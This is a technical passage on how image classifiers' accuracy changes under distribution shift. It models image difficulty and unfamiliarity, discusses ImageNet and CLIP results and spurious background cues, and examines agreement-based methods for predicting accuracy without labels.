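The 4.8% of ImageNet validation images that every standard classifier gets wrong are further evidence against a single difficulty scale. The pre-trained network gets 10% of them right, or 237 images, and zero-shot CLIP gets about 8% right. The 237 images come from 198 classes, and Andreassen and colleagues saw no pattern when they looked through them.

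Any new classifier would get a few of the images that all 67 classifiers missed right, because some of those misses are bad luck. Under the difficulty model with a spread of 3 and 67 classifiers of typical skill, a new classifier of the same skill should get about 0.4% of these images right, and one as good as the best 2018 network about 2%. The measured 8% and 10% are well above both. Andreassen and colleagues conclude that these networks have "a different notion of difficulty".

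One way to describe this is to give each image a second difficulty, κ, for how unfamiliar it is to a network trained only on ImageNet. Each classifier has a weight w for how much unfamiliarity affects it, and it is correct when

τ + wκ + ε < s.

Suppose that τ and κ are independent and normal, and that the new test set raises the mean of κ by m and changes nothing else. By the same steps as for one difficulty, the probit gap is

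w × m/√(σ_τ² + w²σ_κ² + 1).

Classifiers with the same weight have the same gap, so they lie on one line with slope 1. Classifiers with a smaller weight lie on a parallel line above it.

In an invented example with σ_τ² = 8, σ_κ² = 1 and m = 1.11, standard classifiers with w = 1 have a gap of 0.35. All three classifiers in the table have an original accuracy of 76%.

| Weight w | Probit gap | New accuracy |
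|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 63.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 70.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 76.0% |

The human labellers of Shankar et al. would have a weight close to zero. In *Accuracy on the Line*, networks trained on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10 without further training fall on their own line, closer to equal accuracy on both test sets than the standard line. Zero-shot CLIP lies between the two lines. Miller and colleagues infer that part of the drop comes from a bias towards the original data that networks acquire in training, and the rest from images that are harder for all current methods. In the formula, the bias corresponds to κ and the general difficulty to τ.

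Fine-tuning would then move w back towards 1. The large networks of Andreassen and colleagues lose their advantage on ImageNetV2 by the end of fine-tuning but keep some of it on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of ImageNet objects. This is possible if w ends slightly below 1 and κ rises much more on these two test sets than on ImageNetV2.

A model with a second skill can fit almost any classifier above the line, because we can choose the skill's weight after seeing the classifier's accuracy. The fit is informative only if the weight estimated from one shift predicts the same classifier's accuracy on another, which these studies do not test.

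Classifiers can also return to the line without returning to the shared order. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP has almost no advantage on ImageNetV2, but its dominance probabilities are still higher than those of standard classifiers. Mania and Sra left open whether classifiers could lie near a line without meeting their conditions, and this single case suggests that they can.

### Groups of images with misleading cues

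Accuracy also falls for whole groups of images, as in the datasets with spurious correlations in *Accuracy on the Curve*, where the trend stays curved on probit axes. In one of them, most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, so the background is a misleading cue for the minority group of outdoor cats and indoor dogs.

Liang and colleagues trained 500 classifiers on each of six datasets. Three of the datasets had a misleading cue, and their training images were typically 90% majority and 10% minority. In one experiment, they varied only how strongly the cue correlated with the class, keeping the number of training images and the size of each class and group fixed. The curve bent more as the correlation became stronger.

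A bend alone is compatible with one skill per classifier, since difficulty need not be normally distributed. But in some ranges, accuracy on the minority group consistently falls as accuracy on the majority group rises. A single skill per classifier cannot produce this, because new accuracy would then be F₂(F₁⁻¹(original accuracy)), which can only rise as original accuracy rises. The classifiers must therefore differ in at least two respects, such as how well they recognise animals and how much they rely on the background.

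A drop in minority accuracy can lower the overall score on a new test set with a different mix. For example, if a classifier gains 1 point on the majority and loses 2 on the minority, its accuracy rises by 0.7 points on test images with the 90/10 training mix but falls by 0.5 points on a test set with equal numbers from both groups.

The points still lie close to one curve, so a classifier's majority accuracy nearly determines its minority accuracy. But classifiers off the curve are easy to construct. For example, choosing at random between two classifiers for each image gives accuracies on the straight line between their two points. The curve therefore reflects how people train classifiers, and in particular that classifiers trained on the same data learn the same cue to a similar degree.

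Shared cues also affect a method for predicting accuracy without labels. Across many shifts, the agreement between pairs of networks on the old and new images follows nearly the same line as their accuracies, so researchers can estimate the line without labelling the new images. When a cue is misleading, classifiers make the same errors on minority images, which raises their agreement. Liang and colleagues found that the method then overestimates accuracy on the new data.

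*ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting accuracy under distribution shift, gives a more favourable result for agreement. The accuracies predicted from agreement have a rank correlation with the true accuracies of 0.926 on ImageNet-R and 0.979 on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells. The method's original theory assumed that networks' confidence matches their accuracy, but agreement works well on both datasets even though this no longer holds. Rank correlation measures only the order of the predictions, so a method can score well on it and still overestimate every accuracy.
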